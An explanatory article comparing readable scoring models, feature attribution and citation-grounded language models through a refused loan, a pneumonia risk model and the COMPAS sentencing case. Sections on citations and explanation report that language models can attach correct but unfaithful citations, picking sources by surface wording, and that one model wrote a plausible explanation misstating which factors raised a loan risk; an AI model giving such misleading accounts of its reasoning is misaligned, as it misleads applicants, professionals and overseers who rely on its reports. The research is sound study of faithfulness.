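# Choosing between interpretable models, feature attribution and grounded language models by the explanation that is owed

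## Three kinds of model and the explanations they can give

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use statistical models to score people, and increasingly use language models to read files and draft advice. When such a system contributes to a decision, someone may be owed an explanation of that decision. The field that tries to supply these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. It works with three main kinds of system: models simple enough for a person to read, opaque models that a separate method explains afterwards, and large language models that answer in prose and cite documents. Each produces a different kind of explanation, and one that serves a particular purpose well can be useless for another.

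### One refused applicant

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) work through the case of a 34-year-old renter who earns $92,000 a year and asks to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The applicant's credit file shows no earlier default. Suppose a lender refuses the loan.

With a points table, the explanation is a sum of points. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents an algorithm for building such tables from data and includes a five-line table for predicting loan default, based on records from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table uses entries that Pratama and Tseng's case lacks, so suppose the applicant's file also contains a credit inquiry within the past month, ten accounts in good standing and an outside risk estimate of 65, where higher is better.

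| Entry in the credit file | Points in the table | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 | +2 |
| Inquiry date missing (coded −8) | −4 | 0 |
| Satisfactory accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 | +2 |
| Outside risk estimate: 70 or lower | +3 | +3 |
| Outside risk estimate: 79 or lower | +3 | +3 |
| Total | | 10 |

A total of 10 corresponds to an 86.8% risk of default. The applicant can redo the sum and can also see that a missing inquiry date, coded −8, oddly meets the conditions of both the +2 line and the −4 line, for a net of −2. If that date were missing, the same applicant would score 6 and the risk would fall to 59.3%.

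A boosted-tree model provides no such sum. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. It then adds up the trees' outputs to make a prediction. Pratama and Tseng's system combines four boosted models, with 1,650 trees in total, and a neural network, and it puts the applicant's risk at 94%. A separate procedure then assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to that estimate. The size of the loan raised the risk most (+0.33), so on this account the applicant asked for too much money. Renting also raised the risk, while the venture purpose (−0.07), income (−0.06) and age (−0.01) lowered it slightly.

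A language model with citations would answer in sentences. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that checks loans to companies. The language model turns the numbered paragraphs of the bank's lending policy into rules. It then checks the application against each rule in turn and returns a verdict, such as compliant or non-compliant, with a justification from the application's text. For the applicant above, a similar system might answer that paragraph 14 of the policy (an invented example) caps a personal loan at half of annual income, and that the application requests a full year's income. This explanation reads best of the three, but it is the only one that does not describe how a calculation was done.

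### The three families

Both scoring models work on tabular data, with one row per person or case. On such data, a modeller can choose between a model that people can read and one that they cannot.

An inherently interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read and check. Examples include a short rule list, a points table, and an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives no general definition because what counts as readable depends on the field. But the modeller has usually restricted the model's form, for instance by allowing only a few variables.

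A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a model that is not itself readable. The usual form in credit scoring is feature attribution, the signed list in the refused loan example. SHAP, the common software for it, calculates each input's contribution by averaging its effect on the output over every order in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

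*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for telling readable models from explained ones. The parts a person reads must be used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Removing a line from the points table changes the applicant's score, while removing a line from the list of attributions leaves the output at 94%.

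A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Grounding means supplying it with retrieved documents and making it answer from them with citations. People can read those documents, but they still can't read the workings of the network itself. Gao and colleagues survey attempts to build language models that are transparent by design, some of which perform competitively. Others are at an early stage. One design makes the network compose its internal states from a fixed codebook of patterns, and its published results cover only fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

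A system can explain a decision in prose without belonging to this family. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter to an applicant from a German credit dataset. The letter compares the applicant's 70% risk with a 25% limit, names the 48-month term as the strongest factor and suggests a term nearer 18 months. A language model wrote the letter, but a different model made the prediction. The letter is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and it can be no more reliable than the analysis it is based on.

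### The model, the decision and the claim

Explaining how a model behaves in general is a different task from explaining what it did with one person. A points table does both, since the same five lines apply to everybody. With an opaque model, the general explanation may not hold for a particular person. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained a boosted-tree model on 1.1 million loans from the US platform Lending Club and averaged its attributions over the loans of a later year. Interest rate, loan term, home ownership, debt-to-income ratio and number of open accounts ranked highest, and the overall ranking barely differed from the year before.

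A supervisor might find that stability reassuring, but a refused applicant would learn very little from it. In Pratama and Tseng's system, income was the third most influential input overall, yet it pushed the output in its more common direction in only 53% of the 100 cases they explained. An applicant could not learn from any general statement about that model whether income had helped or hurt their own case.

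An earlier default ranks only sixteenth of seventeen inputs in the same system's attributions, because the loan grade, which depends on credit history, already reflects it. Pratama and Tseng point out that a refusal notice omitting the default might be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

Reasons for a decision are also easy to confuse with evidence for a claim, and this confusion does more damage. A reason here is something that caused the system to produce its output. Evidence is something that supports a statement, however anyone arrived at it. A citation provides evidence for a statement but does not show why a system made a decision.

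Tiwari's prototype deliberately keeps feature attributions separate from policy text. For one high-risk applicant from 2018, it assembles a default probability of 61%, seven attributions and two items from a lending policy. The attributions concern the score, while the policy items come from a document search that does not affect it.

Separating them is harder when a single language model both writes the answer and attaches the citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training may write "Berlin" and then cite any passage that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, because the passage did not influence the answer. In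 the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) likewise treats the causal influence of cited documents as an assumption that usually goes unchecked.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a version of the test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Nothing else in the context had changed, so the pasted words alone account for the switch. On three question sets with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the passage with the pasted words for between 9% and 15% of claims, compared with 3% on a set with passages from the wider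 web.

Those rates come from a small model tested with an artificial lure, so they are not an estimate of the error rate for a commercial product. They do show that a model can choose a citation by its surface wording when the answer came from another source.

Citations are still useful to a reader who wants to check a claim. A loan officer can open the policy and determine whether a loan breaches paragraph 14, regardless of how the language model produced its answer. If the officer then refuses the loan because of the breach, that reason is the officer's own, and the officer is responsible for it.

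### Faithfulness, plausibility, auditability and accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a defendant's risk score for the model's real reasoning.

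Pratama and Tseng gave the attributions for the 34-year-old applicant to a language model to write up, and it produced a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The explanation attributed the high risk to age, income, home ownership and the venture purpose, although age, income and the venture purpose had each lowered the risk. It also left out the loan amount, by far the largest factor. This is one case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and Pratama and Tseng do not estimate how often the error occurs. But the explanation reads well, and a loan officer who had not seen the attributions would have no reason to doubt it.

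The attribution scores themselves need some caution. Pratama and Tseng had averaged the scores from two methods, SHAP and LIME, the latter of which fits a simple model around each case. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. Checking the prose against the attributions therefore catches errors in how the prose reports them, but doesn't test how well they describe the model.

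Asking readers whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and that the measurement problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. They also want evidence before anyone accepts the label "inherently interpretable", because researchers had applied it to the attention weights inside language networks and later work cast doubt on that claim. This concern is slight for a five-line points table but greater for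 a readable model with several hundred terms.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can reproduce and test a model's output and its explanation. Anyone can check the points table by hand. Tiwari stores the model, the data preparation, the attribution program and the cut-off as separate files, and reloads them to confirm that they produce the same numbers. A language model's output can vary from run to run. When Voboril extracted rules from the same lending policy five times, 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared every time and the other four appeared in only some runs. An auditor would need to know which set of rules the bank used when it made the decision.

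Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and it misleads when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Tiwari's model classified 65% of the 2018 loans correctly. Predicting repayment for every loan would have been correct for 84% of them, because only 16% defaulted, but it would have been useless to a lender. AUC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a loan that defaulted, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Tiwari's model has an AUC of 0.71. Neither accuracy nor AUC measures the quality of an explanation, because an explanation can be faithful to a poor model.

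### Who needs an account, and for what

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that a requirement for explanation must state who needs it, in which context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it. For systems that decide or advise, four recipients of explanations come up repeatedly.

- The affected person may want to correct wrong data, to contest the decision, or to get a different outcome next time. Correction requires the data that the system used, and a contest requires the grounds of the decision. For next time the person needs to know what change would be enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a loan applicant who asks whether earning more would suffice.
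- The professional user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, needs to check the output before relying on it. Günther and colleagues' doctor asks how a change in a patient's blood pressure would alter the prediction.
- The supervisor or court wants to know whether the stated reason is the one that operated, and so depends on faithfulness and auditability more than on easy reading.
- The developer needs to find faults. Rudin recalls a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City in which different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from being able to interpret the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

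One explanation seldom serves all of a person's purposes. For this reason, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how lay people interpret explanations of credit predictions, explained each applicant's result in three ways: the importance of each input, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the prediction changes as one input varies. The German refusal letter also mixes purposes. It gives the long loan term as the reason for refusal, then offers advice about the next application. An applicant who wanted to dispute the 48-month figure could use only the reason.

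The recipient's purpose also determines whether evidence can replace reasons. A doctor checking a recommended dose can use a well-cited guideline and may not care how the system found it. A person contesting a loan refusal needs to know what counted against them, and a citation to the lending policy shows this only if the lender applied that policy.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Researchers disagree about whether explaining opaque models is worth the effort, and Rudin argues that it is not, at least where the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the recipient cannot tell where. Rudin adds that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, so accuracy often doesn't justify using them.

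*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with several dozen signatories, makes a similar case against post-hoc explanations of deep neural networks and language models. It recommends expert verification of outputs and analysis of models' internals instead, but accepts that explanation tools help with debugging. Günther and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and propose that the provider attach a card saying in plain words how far each explanation holds and what the recipient may conclude from it.

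Rudin's first argument seems to prove less than Rudin claims, since an incomplete explanation can still be good enough to correct an error or contest a refusal. The argument about accuracy is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the data. In Pratama and Tseng's comparison, a readable logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.87, against 0.95 for the ensemble. On 6,517 test applications it wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers, while the ensemble wrongly flagged 40. The readable model did much worse, but Pratama and Tseng did not try a points table or an additive model, and Rudin's claim concerns carefully prepared data, so a better readable model may well have been available.

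## A hospital's pneumonia model: additive models that can be read

Before a hospital uses a model to help decide who gets a bed, the model's developers and the hospital's doctors must judge whether it is safe. They need an account of the whole model, because a fault may harm future patients. The standard example comes from a US pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and then fit a new model that people can read to one of its datasets.

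### The asthma rule

The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Home treatment costs less, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. On a second set, their AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

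The researchers also tried a method that learns if-then rules. The rules were less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read them, and one rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

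Accuracy tests could not have exposed this fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule would have improved the predictions. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and says it is still not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

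The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they had not found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project therefore used logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

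### How an additive model works

Logistic regression is easy to correct but rigid, since each input can only push the risk up or down in a straight line. Caruana and colleagues used a more flexible family, the generalized additive model, and added terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability p into log odds, log(p/(1−p)), a scale on which any sum corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, contributes at each of its values. Each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs, and people can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

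The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this kind. It learns its curves by what Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, call cyclic gradient boosting:

1. Every curve starts flat at zero, so every patient gets the baseline risk.
2. The program takes one input, say age, and fits a small decision tree to the current errors using age alone. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve.
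3. It recalculates the errors, moves to the next input and does the same.
4. After the last input it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle many times. Each finished curve is the sum of all the small trees for that input.
5. It then ranks pairs of inputs by how well they explain the remaining errors, and learns terms for the best few.

In ordinary boosted trees, a single tree can split on several inputs, so the effect of asthma may differ between two patients for reasons that are hard to trace. In an EBM without pairwise terms, asthma has the same effect on every patient's log odds, so a doctor can check the asthma curve once for all patients.

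Reading one patient's prediction takes a single addition. The example below uses an invented 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5°C. The contributions for age and fever are approximate values from the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. The asthma value is invented, and the other inputs contribute nothing in this example.

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (about 10% of patients die) | −2.20 |
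| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^1.15) converts the total into a 24% risk of death. Unlike the feature attributions for the refused loan applicant, these numbers are the ones the model added to make its prediction, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

### Finding and editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues used the second set of records from the 1990s, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. The model had 46 inputs, including medical history, blood tests and chest X-rays. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also built a model of readmission to hospital within 30 days, using about 196,000 patients for training and 101,000 for testing.

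| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and effectively tied with boosting on readmission. Caruana and colleagues did not rerun the neural networks, but according to the abstract of a later talk on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s on the same data.

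The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single inputs and 10 for pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can remove the term, which raises the invented patient's predicted risk from 24% to 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term's value for asthma is set to +0.30, the patient's predicted risk becomes 37%. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

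The new value has to come from medical judgement, because most of the asthma patients in the records received intensive care and there is little evidence of what happens without it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be a worse fix. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining can shift the remaining curves, because inputs are correlated. Part of the asthma effect might then reappear under chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to recognise.

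The researchers already knew about the asthma effect, so finding it again is weak evidence that reading a model exposes unknown faults. The other findings are better evidence. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if investigation confirmed it. The heart-rate curve exposed a quirk in the data. The recorded rate was zero in 91% of cases and never between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded every normal rate as zero.

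This kind of review gets much harder as models grow. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, mainly because of frequent hospital stays, those six terms add about 1.5 to the log-odds, only about 30% of the rise of about 5 needed to reach 93% from the baseline. The list helps a doctor understand the patient, but nobody deciding whether to deploy the model could check all 4,000 terms, so a dangerous term that affects only a small group could easily go unnoticed.

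### What the curves do not show

An additive model explains its predictions exactly, but it does not show what causes the outcome. The asthma term described both the model and the records correctly, yet asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. The doctors wanted to know how patients would fare if they were not admitted, but the records showed only how patients fared with the care they received.

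The same problem affects terms that look harmless. Patients without a recorded blood urea test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who seem healthy. Cancelling the test would not make anyone safer. The age curve jumps at about 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second how doctors treat the very old. Either could also be an artefact of the model or of inputs it lacks. The curves make these patterns visible, but explaining them takes medical knowledge or more data.

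### The cost in accuracy

The pneumonia results fit Rudin's claim that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones. Two hospital datasets and a few rival methods are too few to settle it, and both kinds of model have improved since 2015.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of readable models. It tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79. Four methods, including the EBM, were in both groups. The EBM ranked first for quantities, although its scores were not significantly better than those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and the scores of most other methods were hard to tell apart.

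Billa and colleagues' results show that the EBM is a sensible readable model to test against opaque ones. Their study did not include any opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one.

In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) compared an EBM with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, over 1,000 random splits of six datasets.

| Dataset | AUC, EBM without pairs | AUC, XGBoost |
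|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Adult income | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Bank marketing | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| German credit | 0.792 | 0.815 |

XGBoost scored higher in every comparison, but its lead on breast cancer was almost zero. Its largest lead, 0.023 on German credit, is about as big as the variation between random splits. Zhao and Welsch also switched off the EBM's pair terms, so the table may overstate how much performance an additive model loses.

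Pair terms can make an EBM much more accurate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models with mostly default settings on several datasets, including one on bicycle rentals. On the rentals data, the typical error was 99.8 for an EBM without pairs, 49.4 for one with pairs and 40.6 for XGBoost. Koike attributes this improvement from pairs to strong interactions between the inputs. For example, the hour of the day plausibly affects rentals differently on working days and at weekends. Even with pairs, the EBM's error was 22% higher than XGBoost's. On California house prices, the EBM with pairs had a slightly lower error than XGBoost, 0.462 against 0.469.

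The EBM compares less well in larger benchmarks. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They rank methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. In one of their tables, a tuned EBM scores 1,292, against 1,446 for XGBoost and 1,532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. Those gaps imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM about 71% of the time and LightGBM would beat it about 80% of the time.

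Elo counts wins but not their size, so a method that always loses by 0.001 gets a very low rating. Improvability is more informative here because it measures how far the best method's error lies below a given method's error, averaged over datasets, as *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) explains. In October 2026, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported an improvability of 16.4% for a tuned EBM on the same benchmark, which by then had 99 entries. If the error is one minus the AUC, reducing it by 16.4% would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.875. Improvability overstates the EBM's deficit against any single rival, because the best method can differ between datasets.

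The top entries are now mostly tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. The user supplies past cases with their outcomes, plus the new case, and the network predicts the new outcome without further training. Prior Labs' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks its 220-million-parameter model first on TabArena. The model's strongest version beat the best model of any other type on 96% of data splits.

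Jia and colleagues, including Caruana, found a smaller difference on small regression datasets. Among six models, an earlier version of TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, an EBM about 2.3 and XGBoost 3.30. TabPFN had identified which inputs the EBM should combine, so their results are not fully independent. They do suggest that an opaque model can usefully find interactions for a readable model that makes the predictions.

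These rankings have two limits for a hospital. TabArena includes only datasets that can sensibly be split at random into training and test cases, but a hospital often wants to use a model on later patients or at another site. Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional neural networks still lead on data split by time or by group, and on large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on time and group splits with up to 100,000 rows. Erickson and colleagues also tested the datasets as they found them, and note that designing better inputs could change the ranking.

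A foundation model also gives a safety reviewer very little to inspect. It has no asthma curve, and it would probably learn the asthma pattern if given the 1990s records. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) partly addresses this by replacing the network's last step with a weighted average of past outcomes, so a doctor could see which earlier patients determined a prediction. Accuracy on 55 datasets was on par with that of existing foundation models. But the network still computes which patients count as similar, and that part remains opaque.

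Readable models seem to be about as accurate as opaque ones on the two hospital problems, on breast cancer and on California house prices. They are less accurate than well-tuned opaque models on bicycle rentals, and probably on many of the TabArena datasets. A hospital can measure the difference by training both kinds on its own records. A higher AUC would not be enough reason to choose the opaque model, since some of the advantage could come from patterns like the asthma rule.

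### Curves too jagged to read

Some researchers doubt that additive models are as readable as their supporters claim. Koike argues that EBM curves often have so many irregular bumps and jumps that practitioners cannot interpret them or compare them with existing knowledge. In Koike's plots of an EBM for survival on the *Titanic*, the curves for age and fare are irregular, and there are so many plots that the whole model is hard to grasp.

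Koike's alternative adds up a few components, each covering two inputs and shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. Eight numbers fix the position, height and shape of each component. A version that predicts survival on the *Titanic* has three components. For one passenger, they contribute +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097 to a baseline of −0.010, which gives a 13% chance of survival. The −2.012 comes from the component for age and ticket class, which lowers the chances of adults in third class.

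The simpler shapes reduce accuracy somewhat. With 15 components, the error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, lower than for an EBM without pairs but clearly higher than for one with them. On California house prices, the error was 0.589, higher than for either EBM.

Koike bases the case against the EBM on looking at plots and did not test whether people understand one model better than the other. The *Titanic* data also cover only 712 passengers, and small samples tend to produce jagged curves. The pneumonia model was trained on 9,847 patients, and its age curve was flat up to about 50 and then rose fairly steadily, apart from the two jumps. Caruana and colleagues also drew error bars by refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the patients. They dismissed an apparent fall in risk after age 100 as probably unreal because the bars were wide above age 90.

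Some of the irregular detail is useful. When Caruana and colleagues fitted smoother curves to the pneumonia data, accuracy fell to nearly that of logistic regression. Replacing exact values with age bands and other ranges chosen by medical experts lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

Zhao and Welsch go further and replace each curve with at most two cut-offs, one low and one high, when the outcome is yes-or-no. This brings the model closer to the rule lists and points tables used for criminal risk scores. Its AUC was 0.775 on the German credit data, against 0.792 for the EBM, and 0.988 on the breast cancer data, against 0.991. But on three datasets, it lost the least accuracy of the models compared when the researchers removed values or added noise.

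One of its rules for advanced liver disease applies when bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, reaches 5.94 mg/dL. A doctor can compare that number with the normal upper limit of 1.2. But the rule adds nothing to the predicted risk of a patient at 5.9, which is almost five times the normal limit.

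## Criminal risk scores: short rules, point systems and COMPAS

The doctors who reviewed the pneumonia model could look at every curve in it, but a defendant facing sentencing may not be able to inspect the model that scores them, because it can be a company's trade secret. The defendant needs to check the facts behind the score and dispute how they affected it. The judge has to decide how much weight to give the score, and must give reasons that a higher court can review.

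### What Eric Loomis asked to see

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a US risk assessment from Northpointe, now called Equivant. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

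In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether the use of COMPAS had violated Loomis's right to due process. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighed each factor and turned the factors into a score, which Northpointe keeps secret. Without that information, he argued, nobody could verify the score, and he could not refute the bar chart that showed it. His expert witness added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

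The court replied that Loomis could check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, and the judge had seen the same copy. He could also use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the inputs helps a defendant find errors in the data but not in the weighting, so Loomis had no way to show whether COMPAS gave far too much weight to his arrests.

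The secrecy also left a factual dispute unresolved. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor in itself, while the State said the tool only compared each defendant with others of the same gender. The court ruled that either use was acceptable because taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate.

Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider COMPAS scores, within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

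- the company has withheld how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
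- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

A judge who is warned to be careful with the score but cannot see its weights has little basis for deciding how careful to be. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score.

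Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, so access may not explain it. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system with changed inputs. With that right, Loomis could have entered six arrests instead of 12 and seen how his score changed, without learning Northpointe's weights.

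### A secret model may still be a simple one

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for anyone to follow, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS seems to be the second kind. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation describes a weighted sum. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give the formula for the violence score, which amounts to this:

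Violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are scores calculated from 26 questionnaire answers. This additive model has fewer terms than the pneumonia model. Rudin thinks people could read it if Northpointe published it, but its simple form doesn't help a defendant while the weights stay secret.

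Outsiders cannot confirm that the documentation is correct, either. Rudin and colleagues tested it on scores from Broward County, Florida. At each age, the lowest violence score should belong to someone arrested for the first time who has nothing else counting against them. If the documented formula is right, a plot of those lowest scores against age should be a straight line. The plot was curved instead, with each extra year of age lowering the score by about 0.205 up to age 22 but by only 0.025 after 48.

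The test assumes that the data include such a person at most ages, which the researchers could check for only part of the questionnaire. They conclude that the documentation is probably wrong about age, but only the designers of COMPAS can confirm whether it is.

Rudin and colleagues also found defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. Typing errors or missing records could explain these scores, or COMPAS may give less weight to criminal history than people expect. Rudin calculates that if staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error, since each has over 130 entries. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%. That may overstate the problem, because the documented formula for the violence score uses only 28 entries, so errors would affect about 25% of those scores. With three entries, the share would be 3%.

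### Finding the best short list of rules

In a rule list, the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, describe an algorithm for finding such lists in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They applied it to Broward County records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. One resulting list predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

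1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 22-year-old man with two prior convictions is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts a new charge. His lawyer can see exactly what to dispute. If one of the convictions belongs to somebody else, none of the first three rules fits and the prediction changes. The lawyer can also ask why the prediction would change on the client's 23rd birthday.

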